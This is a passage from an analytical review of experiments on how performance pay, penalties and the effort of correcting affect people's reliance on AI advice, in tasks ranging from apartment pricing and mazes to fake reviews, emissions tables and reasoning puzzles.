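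The main measure was the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that they cover when they revise:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses €60, sees an algorithm's estimate of €100, and settles on €80 has moved €20 of a possible €40, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had stayed at €60 and 1 if they had adopted the algorithm's estimate. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the possible movement is then zero.

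Both kinds of performance-related pay increased the weight of advice. They also made people spend longer on each apartment. These are the differences from fixed pay among participants who received ordinary AI advice, with italics for those that were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level:

| Apartments | Added weight of advice, performance pay | Added weight of advice, tournament | Added seconds, performance pay | Added seconds, tournament |
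|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.14 | *0.05* | 24 | 20 |
| Second to fifth | 0.09 | 0.06 | 8 | *5* |
| Sixth to tenth | 0.09 | 0.07 | *4* | *4* |

People mostly stopped taking extra time as they got used to the task, but they continued to rely more on advice. In the example above, an increase of 0.09 would move the final estimate from €80 to €83.60.

Mentioning human experts also made participants rely on the advice more, but mainly when participants' pay was fixed. On the first apartment, mentioning experts raised the weight of advice by 0.09 under fixed pay and made no real difference under performance pay. How the experts had contributed did not seem to matter. In a follow-up survey, 1,516 people each read one of six descriptions of how the estimate was made, such as the experts adjusting the AI's estimate or the AI adjusting theirs. Every description got an average credibility rating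 of about 6 out of 10.

### More effort and more reliance together

In this experiment, people given performance pay worked harder and accepted more advice, whereas the simplest version of the effort-based account predicts that they would work harder and therefore accept less. Almost all the extra time went into the first estimate, which they made before seeing the algorithm's figure, and they did not spend noticeably longer deciding what to do with the advice. For people with ordinary AI advice, performance pay added an average of about 7 seconds per apartment across the ten apartments, 6 of which went into the first estimate.

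People may have saved effort when they knew advice was coming. Under fixed pay, they spent about 6 seconds less on their first estimate than people who would get no advice. Performance-related pay added about 5 seconds among people who expected advice, which nearly made up the difference. But the extra time did not make their first estimates more accurate.

Pay did not greatly change people's opinion of the algorithm either. Those on performance pay rated it about as credible as those on fixed pay did, and those in the tournament rated it only slightly higher. Yet they reported using it more, averaging about 55 points compared with about 47 under fixed pay. Their reported use of the information in the listing did not change.

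Perhaps people already thought the algorithm was better than they were, and pay made them act on that belief, as may have happened in the conformity experiments with hard tasks. It's also possible that spending longer on a first estimate showed people how little they knew about Vienna apartment prices, so they trusted their own answer less without trusting the algorithm more. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

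Either way, relying more on the algorithm was a good idea. When Greiner and colleagues predicted the actual price from the algorithm's estimate and the participant's first estimate, the algorithm's got a weight of about 0.85 and the participant's only about 0.05, so the participant's estimate added almost nothing to the algorithm's.

Yet pay improved accuracy surprisingly little. At every stage of the experiment, having advice reduced the average error at least four times as much as either pay scheme did. Tournament pay reduced errors on the second to fifth apartments, mainly among people without advice. Neither scheme clearly improved overall accuracy among people with advice. An early abstract, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that pay improved performance both with and without advice, but the later analysis doesn't support this for people who had advice. The *Introduction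 to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal that published the experiment, says more cautiously that pay increased reliance without reducing performance.

Greiner and colleagues suspect that large differences between people hid a small benefit. Some made much better first estimates than others, and some moved much further toward the advice. The researchers recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in a group had given the advice that group's average weight. After this adjustment, performance pay did reduce the error, but tournament pay still made no clear difference.

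### Why pay had opposite effects

The older and newer experiments differ in several ways, and none of the differences fully explains why pay reduced reliance in one case and increased it in the other.

The honors formula may have looked easy to beat because participants knew it would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The price algorithm had learned from thousands of listings, and someone who had never rented out an apartment in Vienna had little reason to expect to do better. But pay slightly increased the use of the formula in Neumann and colleagues' study, even though participants were told that it explained only 25.3 percent of the variation in grades, which hardly sounds more impressive than being right 70 percent of the time.

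Greiner and colleagues classified 641 of the 989 people who received advice as overconfident. Performance pay increased the weight of advice in this group by 0.08, compared with 0.15 among the others. The smaller increase among overconfident people is in the expected direction, but they still relied on the algorithm more when they earned more for being accurate.

Neumann and colleagues' participants did not gradually rely less on the formula during a session, even though they saw the correct grade after every prediction. Seeing the formula fail could make people abandon it, especially when each failure costs them money, but this result shows that feedback alone isn't enough to make pay reduce reliance.

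The experiments also differed little in whether extra effort could help. In the honors task, it was useless by design. Reading the personal statements did not help either, because the grade formula would have given a rating of them zero weight. The apartment photos and descriptions could have revealed something that the algorithm missed, but participants' own estimates show that they learned very little from them.

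The response format is a more promising explanation. A student either wins honors or doesn't, so a participant who doubts the formula has to accept or reject its answer. With a price or a grade, the same person can move partway toward the advice. If the true price in the earlier example is €90, the person who moves from €60 to €80 reduces their error from €30 to €10 while giving some weight to their own judgment. A slightly wrong estimate also looks less like a failure than a wrong yes-or-no prediction, and Neumann and colleagues paid people for near misses. This explanation fits all three results, but no experiment here compared the two formats with everything else held constant.

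The old result may also have been partly chance, since a difference of three percentage points over 20 predictions is weak evidence. Greiner and colleagues had far more participants, so their finding deserves more weight for numerical advice. It doesn't show that pay would have the same effect on yes-or-no decisions, especially among people who think they can beat the algorithm.

### When following less advice is worse

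Relying more on advice is not always better either. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* summarizes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), who found that people tend to give an algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks. As a result, they follow the advice too closely when they have such information and not closely enough when they don't. Telling them which facts the algorithm uses reduces the problem.

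If pay only increases that fixed weight, it will make answers more accurate when the algorithm is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Suppose the person who guessed €60 was correct and the algorithm's €100 was too high. An extra 0.09 of weight would move their final answer another €3.60 away from the truth. Pay would have increased overreliance in this case, even if it improved the person's estimates on average.

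The honors task shows the opposite danger, because an experimenter who looked only at overreliance would conclude that the bonus had worked, although the people who received it made more mistakes. By a rough estimate, people overrode one prediction in ten without pay and one in six with it, which would mean that the share of wrong predictions they followed fell from 90 percent to a little over 82 percent.

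## Larger bonuses and threatened losses in maze and fake-review tasks

In the grade and apartment-price experiments, people usually did best by moving toward the algorithm's answer, and they had little way to tell when it was wrong. In a maze, however, anyone who doubts a suggested exit can trace the path to find out whether it is correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test whether a larger bonus makes people accept fewer wrong predictions.

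### One cent or fifty cents per maze

Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, and an AI suggested which one was the true exit. The researchers simulated the AI so they could decide when it was wrong. For the bonus experiment, they used their largest mazes, on a 50 by 50 grid, and recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Half saw only the suggestion, while the other half also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Everyone earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

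Mazes are a favorable setting for the effort-based account because solving one takes patience but no special knowledge. A person who accepts a wrong exit could nearly always have found the mistake by working longer. The researchers also tried to keep trust in the AI constant by never telling people how accurate it was and, after the practice rounds, giving no feedback on whether answers were right.

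Their other experiments had already shown that the effort of checking matters in this task. When the screen showed only the suggestion, people accepted more wrong ones as the mazes got bigger. On the hardest mazes, they accepted fewer when they could see a highlighted path. One group of 15 people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, people chose between higher pay and easier checking. On medium-sized mazes, they gave up about 2 cents more for a highlighted path than for a written list of directions.

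The larger bonus also reduced overreliance, by an estimated 0.93 (95 percent interval 0.41 to 1.46). The paper's appendix gives the formula of the statistical model but not the scale of this estimate. The scale can't be percentage points, because the same kind of model gave a difference of 41.7 for the blue paths, with an interval that reached 154. These numbers would make sense as differences in log-odds, which have no upper limit when one of the rates is zero.

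On that reading, the larger bonus divided the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 2.5 (interval 1.5 to 4.3). A person who accepted half of the wrong suggestions with a 1-cent bonus would accept about 28 percent with a 50-cent bonus, and a person who accepted 70 percent would drop to about 48 percent.

Multiplying the pay by 50 had a sizeable effect, but making the check easier by highlighting the path had a larger one. Highlighting divided the odds by about 12, which would take the first person from 50 percent to 8 percent. The analysis of pay combines people with and without the highlighted path, so it doesn't show whether the bonus helped both groups equally.

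It is a little surprising that 50 cents was enough. In pilot tests, people working alone got 83.5 percent of mazes right, averaged over all sizes, while the AI was right 80 percent of the time in most of the experiments. Under the accept-or-solve rule, that 3.5-point advantage is worth less than 2 cents per maze, even at the higher rate. People who made the effort probably expected to do much better than average if they were careful. Some may have liked the puzzles, as a few participants said.

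### Problems with the maze design

Vasconcelos and colleagues had everyone work at both rates because people judge a sum of money by comparing it with some reference point. This may also have exaggerated the effect, since seeing both rates makes 50 cents look generous and 1 cent look insulting. Part of the difference could come from people who stopped trying on the 1-cent mazes, and the study had no flat-pay group to check this. A visible change in pay also gives people a hint about what the researchers expect.

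The researchers preregistered the experiment by filing a public plan before collecting the data. They did not specify in the plan that the two rates would come in separate blocks, a minor departure that they disclose in the paper. The blocks make it possible to compare people on only the first half of the session, before anyone had seen the other rate, which would remove the contrast between the two. The published analysis combines both halves.

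Participants also had few chances to overrely. The paper's description implies 16 mazes per person, four with a wrong suggestion, or about two wrong suggestions at each rate. The paper reports the effect of pay only on overreliance, which isn't enough to calculate selectivity. That matters less here than elsewhere, because a person who traces the path will mostly confirm a correct suggestion.

More seriously, nobody solved the mazes alone at the two bonus rates, so the experiment can't show whether the loss from wrong advice shrank. The larger bonus may simply have made people better at mazes, with or without an AI.

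People may respond to higher pay for reasons other than effort. In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) modeled how people decide whether to adopt an AI's recommendation and found that when the stakes are higher, people think the AI is less likely to be correct and rely more on their own judgment. If this also happened in the maze tasks, a change in belief explains part of the result. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people how accurate they thought the AI was, but only at the end, after everyone had worked at both pay rates.

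The result may also depend on how hard it is to take shortcuts in a maze. Before settling on mazes, the researchers started two studies that used questions about Wikipedia articles to test task difficulty and explanations, but stopped both early because the effects did not look large. Many participants with the longer texts said they had skimmed or searched for keywords, so the "hard" version took little extra work. A bonus can make less difference in a task like that, because people can already check the answer quickly.

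### A bonus for checking facts with and without an AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* includes an unaided comparison group, which the maze experiment lacks, but it uses a different task. Its raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. The bonus experiment used 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence in its verdicts, and only 60.5 percent of those verdicts were right. Some raters worked alone, while others saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdicts. Raters earned a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80 percent right.

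The bonus raised the accuracy of people who worked alone from 61.4 to 67.1 percent on the sentences that the AI had misjudged, a barely statistically significant difference. But raters who saw the AI's wrong verdicts did worse than unaided raters on the same sentences, with or without the bonus.

The paper's regression estimates suggest that wrong verdicts cut the odds of a correct rating by about 54 percent without the bonus and about 67 percent with it. Applied to the unaided figures, these reductions would lower accuracy by about 19 points, to roughly 42 percent, without the bonus and by about 27 points, to roughly 40 percent, with it.

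The apparent increase may be an accident, since the researchers ran the assisted bonus groups a week after the others and with different raters, but the figures show no reduction. The bonus led unaided raters to do better work, at least on these harder sentences. Without that comparison, the bonus would have seemed too weak to motivate anyone. Assisted raters also took longer when they could earn it, but they did not answer correctly more often when the AI was wrong.

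This result fits poorly with the maze result, perhaps partly because the tasks require different kinds of checking. People can check a maze exit by tracing the path, but finding the flaw in a plausible verdict is more like discovering a card rule, which higher pay did not help people do. The form of the bonus may also have mattered. Unaided accuracy averaged 67 percent without the bonus, so some raters may have thought they could not reach the 80 percent required for it, whereas each correct maze earned 50 cents.

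### Losing money for misjudging hotel reviews

Extra effort is even less useful in the fake-review task. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people on Prolific to decide whether positive hotel reviews were genuine or invented by a paid writer. People get about 55 percent of these right, barely better than chance. The researchers chose the task partly for this reason, so that differences in skill would not affect how people used the advice.

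Each participant judged 24 reviews. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's verdict, then kept or changed their answer. The AI could classify 86 percent of such reviews correctly, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Its advice was therefore again no better than a coin toss. Participants did not know this, although they had seen the AI make a mistake on one of two practice reviews.

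Pay varied within each person's session:

- For eight reviews, a correct answer earned 50 cents.
- For another eight, a correct answer earned 50 cents and a wrong one cost 80 cents.
- For the remaining eight, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if the person gave it within 30 seconds.

About a third of the participants saw the AI's verdict with no explanation. Another third saw the words that had influenced the verdict highlighted in the review. The rest read a short explanation from ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to justify the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

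The threat of losing money made people try harder. They spent 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer considering the AI's advice, but overall accuracy barely changed. The paper's table gives 55 percent accuracy for final answers both with and without the threatened loss. These exact numbers are unreliable, because the table repeats the same figures for all three explanation groups, while the text reports that ChatGPT's explanations made people significantly more accurate.

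Haduong and Smith measured resistance to wrong advice by how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. With the threatened loss, resistance fell by about 6 percent among people given no explanation and 8 percent among those given ChatGPT's, and stayed the same among those shown highlighted words. Only the drop in the ChatGPT group was statistically significant.

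Under threat of loss, people in the ChatGPT group were also about 5 percent less likely to correct a wrong first answer after right advice, while people shown highlighted words were more likely to. The threat therefore made the ChatGPT group somewhat worse at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. These scores are noisy because each person saw only four wrong verdicts per pay condition and would have started out right on about two of them.

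An early version of the paper, from October 2024, reported that people used AI advice more appropriately when the stakes were high, whether or not they saw an explanation. Haduong and Smith expected the same result in the later experiment, but their data led them to reject the hypothesis. The revised paper reports no consistent benefits from performance pressure, so the early finding is weak support for the idea that threatened losses reduce overreliance.

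Participants spent more time but had no reliable way to use it to get more answers right, so these results are not good evidence against the effort-based account. They described looking for typos, counting specific details, or trying to sense human emotion in the text, and several admitted to guessing.

The belief-based account also fits the results poorly. People who said at the end that they trusted the AI changed their answers less often after seeing its advice, whether it was right or wrong, although one would expect them to change more often. Perhaps they trusted the AI because it had happened to agree with their first answers. Ten participants said they came to rely on it after it agreed with their first few judgments.

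### The amount at stake and the fear of losing it

Loss framing presents pay as something a person can lose through mistakes instead of something they can gain by being right. People tend to mind losing a dollar more than they enjoy gaining one, which psychologists call loss aversion. A penalty might therefore motivate people more than a bonus of the same size, which is why Haduong and Smith chose to threaten losses.

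Their experiment can't show whether the loss frame itself had an effect, because the penalty also raised the stakes from 50 cents to $1.30. Separating the two would take at least one more condition, in which a correct answer earned $1.30 and a wrong one cost nothing. If people behaved the same in that condition as under the penalty, they would be responding to the amount, whereas a difference would point to the frame.

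The penalty also turned the task into a losing bet. Someone who is right 55 percent of the time earns an average of 27.5 cents per review from the bonus alone, but loses an average of 8.5 cents per review when each mistake costs 80 cents. To break even, they would have to be right about 62 percent of the time. The prospect of losing money whatever they did might have made some people anxious and others resigned. But the researchers topped up anyone who earned less than a guaranteed $20 an hour, so participants who counted on this had less to fear.

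Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, also used a bonus that people could lose, and found that those with more at stake followed wrong advice more often. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list. Everyone diagnosed 40 images alone, then the same 40 in a different order with an AI that was right on 28 of them.

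One group stood to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell too low, and the other a £4.50 bonus. The £4.50 group also read that the disease was life-threatening, while the £1.50 group read that it was mild. The larger bonus started to shrink when accuracy fell below 90 percent and vanished at 75 percent, while the smaller one started to shrink below 75 percent and vanished at 60 percent. It's impossible to say which of these differences mattered. After the experiment, Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50.

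The high-stakes group took longer over their diagnoses when they had the AI's help, but they accepted more of its mistakes and were no more accurate overall. This is odd because they had the stronger reason to depart from the AI's advice. Someone who always agreed with the AI would be right 70 percent of the time, enough for part of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one. The high-stakes group had also seen the AI get 6 of 20 practice images wrong.

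Each person had first worked alone under the same stakes, so Johnson could check whether the high-stakes group was worse at the task. The two groups did not differ significantly without the AI. But they had only 24 and 28 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and the increase in overreliance is also uncertain.

Johnson suggests that people found it hard to confirm their own diagnoses and deferred to the AI under pressure. This resembles the conformity experiments, in which people with a stronger incentive to be accurate copied others more when the task was hard. Both groups rated their trust in the AI about the same, so higher stakes don't seem to have improved people's opinion of it.

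In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick with a right answer when the AI disagreed. In the high-stakes group, the estimated link between time and sticking with a right answer was almost zero, so extra time seems to have neither helped nor harmed them. These estimates don't support the paper's stronger claim that people under high stakes deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer.

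### Penalties for miscounting under a time limit

Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a trial at Clemson University, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, that varies the penalty while keeping the reward fixed and measures what people believe about the AI. They planned to have 400 people count objects in pictures like those that websites use to screen out bots. The registration, last updated on September 15, 2026, contains no results and lists the trial as ongoing, with its main sessions due to end on October 7.

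A correct count earns 25 cents. Depending on the group, a wrong count costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, so the stakes are 37.5, 50 or 62.5 cents. Each participant does 30 tasks with an AI available and 30 without, in random order. Every task has a time limit. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so someone who always copied it would earn an average of 12.5 cents per task at the lowest penalty, 8.3 at the middle one and 4.2 at the highest.

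Unlike the maze experiment, this design includes a baseline without AI help. The researchers also record separately whether a person clicks to see the AI's count and whether they click to enter it as their answer. Someone who looks at the count and then enters a different one has at least considered the advice, which the follow rate alone would not show.

The questions about beliefs could be the most informative part. Participants estimate the AI's accuracy, with pay that rewards an honest estimate, and say how many tasks they think they got right in each round. Under the accept-or-solve rule, a higher penalty should reduce copying only among people who think they count better than the AI, and the researchers can use these estimates to identify them. The first two recommendations, one correct and one off by one, come in random order. If that order affects people's opinion of the AI, the researchers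 can see how a change in belief affects reliance while the penalty stays the same.

After these rounds, participants state the most they would pay to have the AI for 30 more tasks. The computer then draws a random price between 5 cents and $1.05, and they buy access if their offer is at least that high. Chupak and colleagues expect offers to increase with the penalty, but the range of prices may be too narrow to show the increase well. For someone who thinks the AI would raise their accuracy by 10 percentage points, access is worth about $1.13 even at the lowest penalty, so they should accept any price the computer can draw.

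The trial won't settle whether losses motivate people more than gains, since every group faces a penalty and a larger penalty always means higher stakes. People facing a higher penalty can concentrate harder, but the time limits stop them from taking as long as they like, which people in the maze task could do. In Haduong and Smith's 30-second condition, participants rushed, finishing in about 20 seconds on average, and some said they just went along with the AI.

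The planned sample of 400 people is large enough to detect a 1.9-point difference in accuracy between working with and without the AI. With about 133 people in each penalty group, the trial can detect a difference between two groups only if the AI's effect on accuracy differs by nearly 5 points. The highest stakes in this trial are also less than twice the lowest, whereas the maze experiment raised them fiftyfold.

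## Pay, correction work and attitudes in an annotation task

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) offered a bonus for accuracy to about half of their 2,784 participants, a sample about seven times as large as the Clemson trial planned. They also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI, and a week earlier they had asked 1,230 of the participants how they felt about AI in general. We can therefore compare the effect of pay with that of effort and, more loosely, with that of attitudes toward AI.

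### Checking figures from company reports

Annotation means labeling data, often to train a machine learning model. An AI can save time by suggesting labels for people to check. In this experiment, US residents recruited through Prolific checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The tables separated emissions from a company's own operations (Scope 1), the electricity it bought (Scope 2) and the rest of its value chain (Scope 3). On one screen, participants read that, according to the AI, a company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes. They had to find the right row and column and mark the figure as correct or incorrect.

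The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, and copied the kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables. Some figures came from the wrong year or scope, some had garbled digits, and some did not fit the definitions shown at the bottom of the screen.

Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the analysis covers the last seven, of which four had a wrong suggestion. The researchers randomly varied three things, which gave eight groups:

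- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- People who marked a figure as incorrect either had to type in the correct one or could just move on.
- People were either offered a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10 percent for accuracy or not. Everyone received a fixed £1.95.

Beck and colleagues measured overreliance as missed errors, the share of wrong suggestions that people marked as correct. They separately measured needless corrections, the share of right suggestions that people marked as incorrect. Accuracy combines both measures.

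### How much the bonus could have helped

The bonus had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. We need to know how precise the estimates are to judge whether it could still have had a useful effect. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives detailed figures from an earlier analysis of the same data.

The table below averages those figures across the groups and converts them to percentage points. The conversion is for a person who would otherwise miss 30 percent of the errors and needlessly correct 37 percent of the right suggestions, roughly the estimated rates for a typical participant. The brackets show approximate 95 percent intervals.

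| Comparison | Change in missed errors | Change in needless corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus offered or not | −0.4 (−2.4 to 1.5) | 0.5 (−1.1 to 2.1) |
| Typed correction required or not | 4.7 (2.6 to 6.8) | −7.2 (−8.7 to −5.8) |
| First three suggestions wrong or right | 0.0 (−1.9 to 2.0) | 0.7 (−0.9 to 2.4) |
| Attitude to AI above or below the median | 7.2 (3.8 to 10.7) | −2.7 (−5.0 to −0.3) |

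The null result for pay is therefore quite precise. The larger bonus in the maze experiment seems to have divided the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 2.5. In the annotation task, even the favorable end of the interval would mean dividing them by only about 1.1. The bonus didn't make people more inclined to reject advice in general either, since needless corrections hardly changed. Its estimated effect on overall accuracy is almost exactly zero, give or take about one percentage point.

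The experiment rules out a large benefit from this bonus, but not a small one that could be worth the money. With four errors per person, a reduction of 2.4 points would mean about one more error caught for every ten people. Since one person in ten won the bonus, catching that error would cost 75 pence, which someone who needs accurate emissions data might be willing to pay.

Among people whose first three suggestions were right, the bonus seemed to reduce missed errors slightly when they could just mark a figure as incorrect, but to increase them slightly when they had to type a correction. Beck found this hard to interpret. It may be due to chance, because the analysis tested many combinations and the pattern largely disappeared among people whose first three suggestions were wrong. Beck and colleagues report that accounting for such combinations did not meaningfully change their main results.

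### The work of disagreeing

Having to type just one number led people to accept more errors, as the effort-based account predicts. Survey researchers have long known that people similarly give answers that spare them follow-up questions.

But the extra work did not make people less accurate. They also made fewer needless corrections, and the two changes roughly canceled out. In the simple comparison, accuracy was 68 percent when people had to type a correction and 66 percent when they did not, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. Based on the figures in the table, selectivity rose by about 2.5 points.

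Both changes make sense if people have to be surer of an error before they act on it. Let q be the chance, in a person's own judgment, that the suggestion is wrong, and let c be the cost of typing a correction. Flagging the figure brings a right answer with probability q, while accepting it brings one with probability 1 − q. Flagging is therefore worthwhile when

(2q − 1) × stakes > c

If flagging a figure requires no typing, a person should flag any figure that is more likely wrong than right. Suppose instead that flagging requires typing a correction, that this effort is as unwelcome as losing 2 pence, and that a right answer earns 10 pence more than a wrong one. Then q, the probability that the figure is wrong, has to exceed 60 percent before flagging is worthwhile. People will therefore accept some wrong figures that they would otherwise have flagged, along with some correct ones that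 looked suspicious.

Effort may be only part of the explanation. People have to find the correct figure before they can type it, so someone who vaguely suspects that 533 is wrong may search the table, find no better number and drop the objection. The typing requirement would then also prevent some needless corrections, which could explain why these fell by more than missed errors rose.

The effort in this experiment also differs from that in the accept-or-solve rule, which is the effort of working out an answer. Here, people could check a figure without typing anything and had extra work only if they disagreed. The result shows that people avoid the extra work of disagreeing, but not how many of them had skipped the checking.

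### Skeptics caught more errors

In the survey a week before the task, participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favorable attitudes missed more errors in the task. They also made somewhat fewer needless corrections, but were still less accurate overall. Beck and colleagues report that attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long people spent on the task. If enthusiasts missed errors only because they rushed, comparing people who took about the same time should have removed most of the gap. This gives some support to the belief-based account, although people can have a screen open without examining the table.

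The results do not establish that beliefs matter more than pay, because there are problems with the inferences from both attitudes and pay. People who thought well of AI accepted more of its mistakes, while money made no difference, as one would expect if people deferred to the AI because they thought it was right.

### A weak test of pay

Only one person in ten could win the bonus, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence, less than 4 percent of the fixed fee. If one more correct answer raised someone's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, that answer would be worth 15 pence. If careful checking made them 10 percentage points more likely to get a table right, it would earn them an average of 1.5 pence. The ten tables took about nine minutes, so at the rate set by the fixed fee, 1.5 pence pays for about four seconds of work.

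People may also have misunderstood how to win the bonus, or not expected to win it. The offer appeared on one screen just before the task, and the paper reports no check that people had read it or knew what counted as accurate. When a suggestion was wrong, the researchers scored a response as accurate if the person marked the suggestion as incorrect, whatever figure they then typed. Participants could reasonably have assumed that the typed figure had to be right too. Flagging a doubtful number would then have looked less likely to help them win, which might explain why the bonus seemed to work less well when people had to type a correction.

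Reaching the top 10 percent probably also depended on a few very hard tables. People caught 82 percent of garbled digits and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or scope, but only 31 percent of errors that broke the definitions. On a table from BlackBerry, only 21 percent of people accepted the suggestion, although it was right. Recognizing this required knowing about two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity, which people could not have learned by trying harder at the task.

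Beck and colleagues suspect that participants were already doing their best. Some wrote that the task itself motivated them, and many took longer than expected. I doubt that everyone was doing their best. In Beck's estimates, if someone in the fastest quarter of participants missed 40 percent of the errors, a similar person in any of the slower quarters would miss only 26 to 28 percent. Among the three slower quarters, extra time made little difference, which may be why time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated overall. Fast workers may differ from slow ones in other ways, but a bonus that got them to slow down could plausibly have helped.

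The paper doesn't compare how long people took with and without the bonus, so we can't tell whether they tried harder for it. The bonus may have been too small to increase effort, or people may have tried harder without doing better, as they do on many judgment problems that researchers have studied without advice.

A clear effect of typing but not of pay is also compatible with the effort-based account, because people have their own reasons to want to be right. Suppose a correct answer feels worth 60 pence to someone, and they would pay 3 pence to avoid the effort of working it out. Under the accept-or-solve rule, they will accept the AI's answer unless they think their own is at least 5 percentage points more likely to be right. A bonus that adds 15 pence to the value of a correct answer lowers this margin to 4 points, while a chore that doubles the effort raises it to 10. These numbers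 are invented, and the example assumes that the chore is part of the effort of solving, but it shows how a person who cares about effort could respond to the typing but hardly to the bonus.

### An even weaker test of belief

The attitude scale was designed to measure general attitudes towards AI, not what people thought of this particular AI. Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025) developed the short scale in *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence* and tested it on about 4,100 people in Germany and the United States. Someone can welcome AI and still doubt that it reads emissions tables well. The belief-based account also depends on how people rate their own ability, which the scale doesn't cover.

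The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so people who liked AI may have differed from skeptics in other ways that affected their work. Novotny and colleagues found that people with more favorable attitudes also tended to have better digital skills, but those skills would probably have helped them with the tables, so they can't easily explain why this group did worse. A general habit of doubting what one reads is more worrying, because it could make people both skeptical of AI and good at finding errors, even if their opinion of AI had no effect on their work.

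Another reason for caution is that the 1,554 participants who never took the survey missed nearly as many errors as the enthusiasts. Their attitudes presumably ranged from hostile to enthusiastic, so one would expect them to perform about halfway between the skeptics and the enthusiasts. The discrepancy could be due to chance. It could also mean that people who answer a survey and come back a week later are more conscientious than average, in which case the link between attitudes and errors might be different in the wider pool of workers.

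The experiment had no group that checked the tables without suggestions, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore can't show whether wrong suggestions did skeptics less harm or skeptics were simply better at reading tables. *Human-AI Complementarity* did include an unaided group. On sentences that the AI had misjudged, raters with the bonus who were given search results and evidence did no worse than people working alone.

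The quality of the first three suggestions was the only randomized factor that might have changed beliefs. If people judge an AI by their first experience, those who started with three errors should have trusted it less and caught more errors later. They did not, and the estimate is about as precise as the one for pay. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with firm opinions of AI that a few examples could not change, or may have judged each figure separately.

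A third possibility is that many people didn't notice how bad the early suggestions were. The paper describes no feedback on whether a suggestion was right, so a person who missed the early errors had no reason to think less of the AI. The researchers also didn't ask how accurate people thought the AI was, which would have shown whether the early errors changed anyone's opinion of it.

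## Pay with feedback when a chatbot gives wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Beck and colleagues' participants never found out which of the AI's suggestions were wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) paid one group for each puzzle they got right and told them after every answer whether it was correct. These people rejected twice as many of a chatbot's wrong answers as a group that got neither the money nor the feedback. But the wrong answers seem to have lowered their accuracy at least as much as the other group's.

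### Seven puzzles and an unreliable assistant

The last of the paper's three experiments had 450 participants, recruited from Prolific. They answered seven puzzles of the kind found in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of the original puzzles, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The right answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles on the last day, but 24 is tempting because it is half of 48. Participants saw reworded versions of such puzzles, which makes it harder to recognize one and recall its answer.

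On six of the seven puzzles, people could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The remaining puzzle came at a random point in the session and had no chatbot, to provide an unaided baseline.

Participants in the paid group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. An entry was worth about 2 cents if there was only one prize. These participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right. The control group got no bonus and no feedback. The paper reports 238 people in the paid group and 212 in the control group, but its percentages and standard errors fit only if those two numbers are swapped.

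### More overrides without a smaller loss

Judging by the standard errors, both groups consulted the chatbot on about six puzzles in ten. When participants consulted it and got a wrong answer, the control group followed it 80.0 percent of the time and the paid group 57.7 percent, so overreliance was lower with pay. When the answer was right, the control group followed it 87.6 percent of the time and the paid group 92.2 percent. Selectivity, the rate of following right answers minus the rate of following wrong ones, was therefore 7.6 percentage points in the control group and 34.5 in the paid group.

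These are impressive improvements. The results look different once we compare them with how well people did alone:

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | Control | Pay and feedback | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% | 21.8 |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% | 12.5 |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% | 14.8 |
| Loss from wrong advice | 11.7 points | 18.7 points | 7.0 |

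Pay and feedback raised accuracy by about 15 points when people received wrong advice and by about 22 points when they received none. The loss from wrong advice therefore grew from 11.7 to 18.7 points. The loss was nearly the same as a share of the answers people would have got right without advice, at 28 percent in the control group and 29 percent in the paid group.

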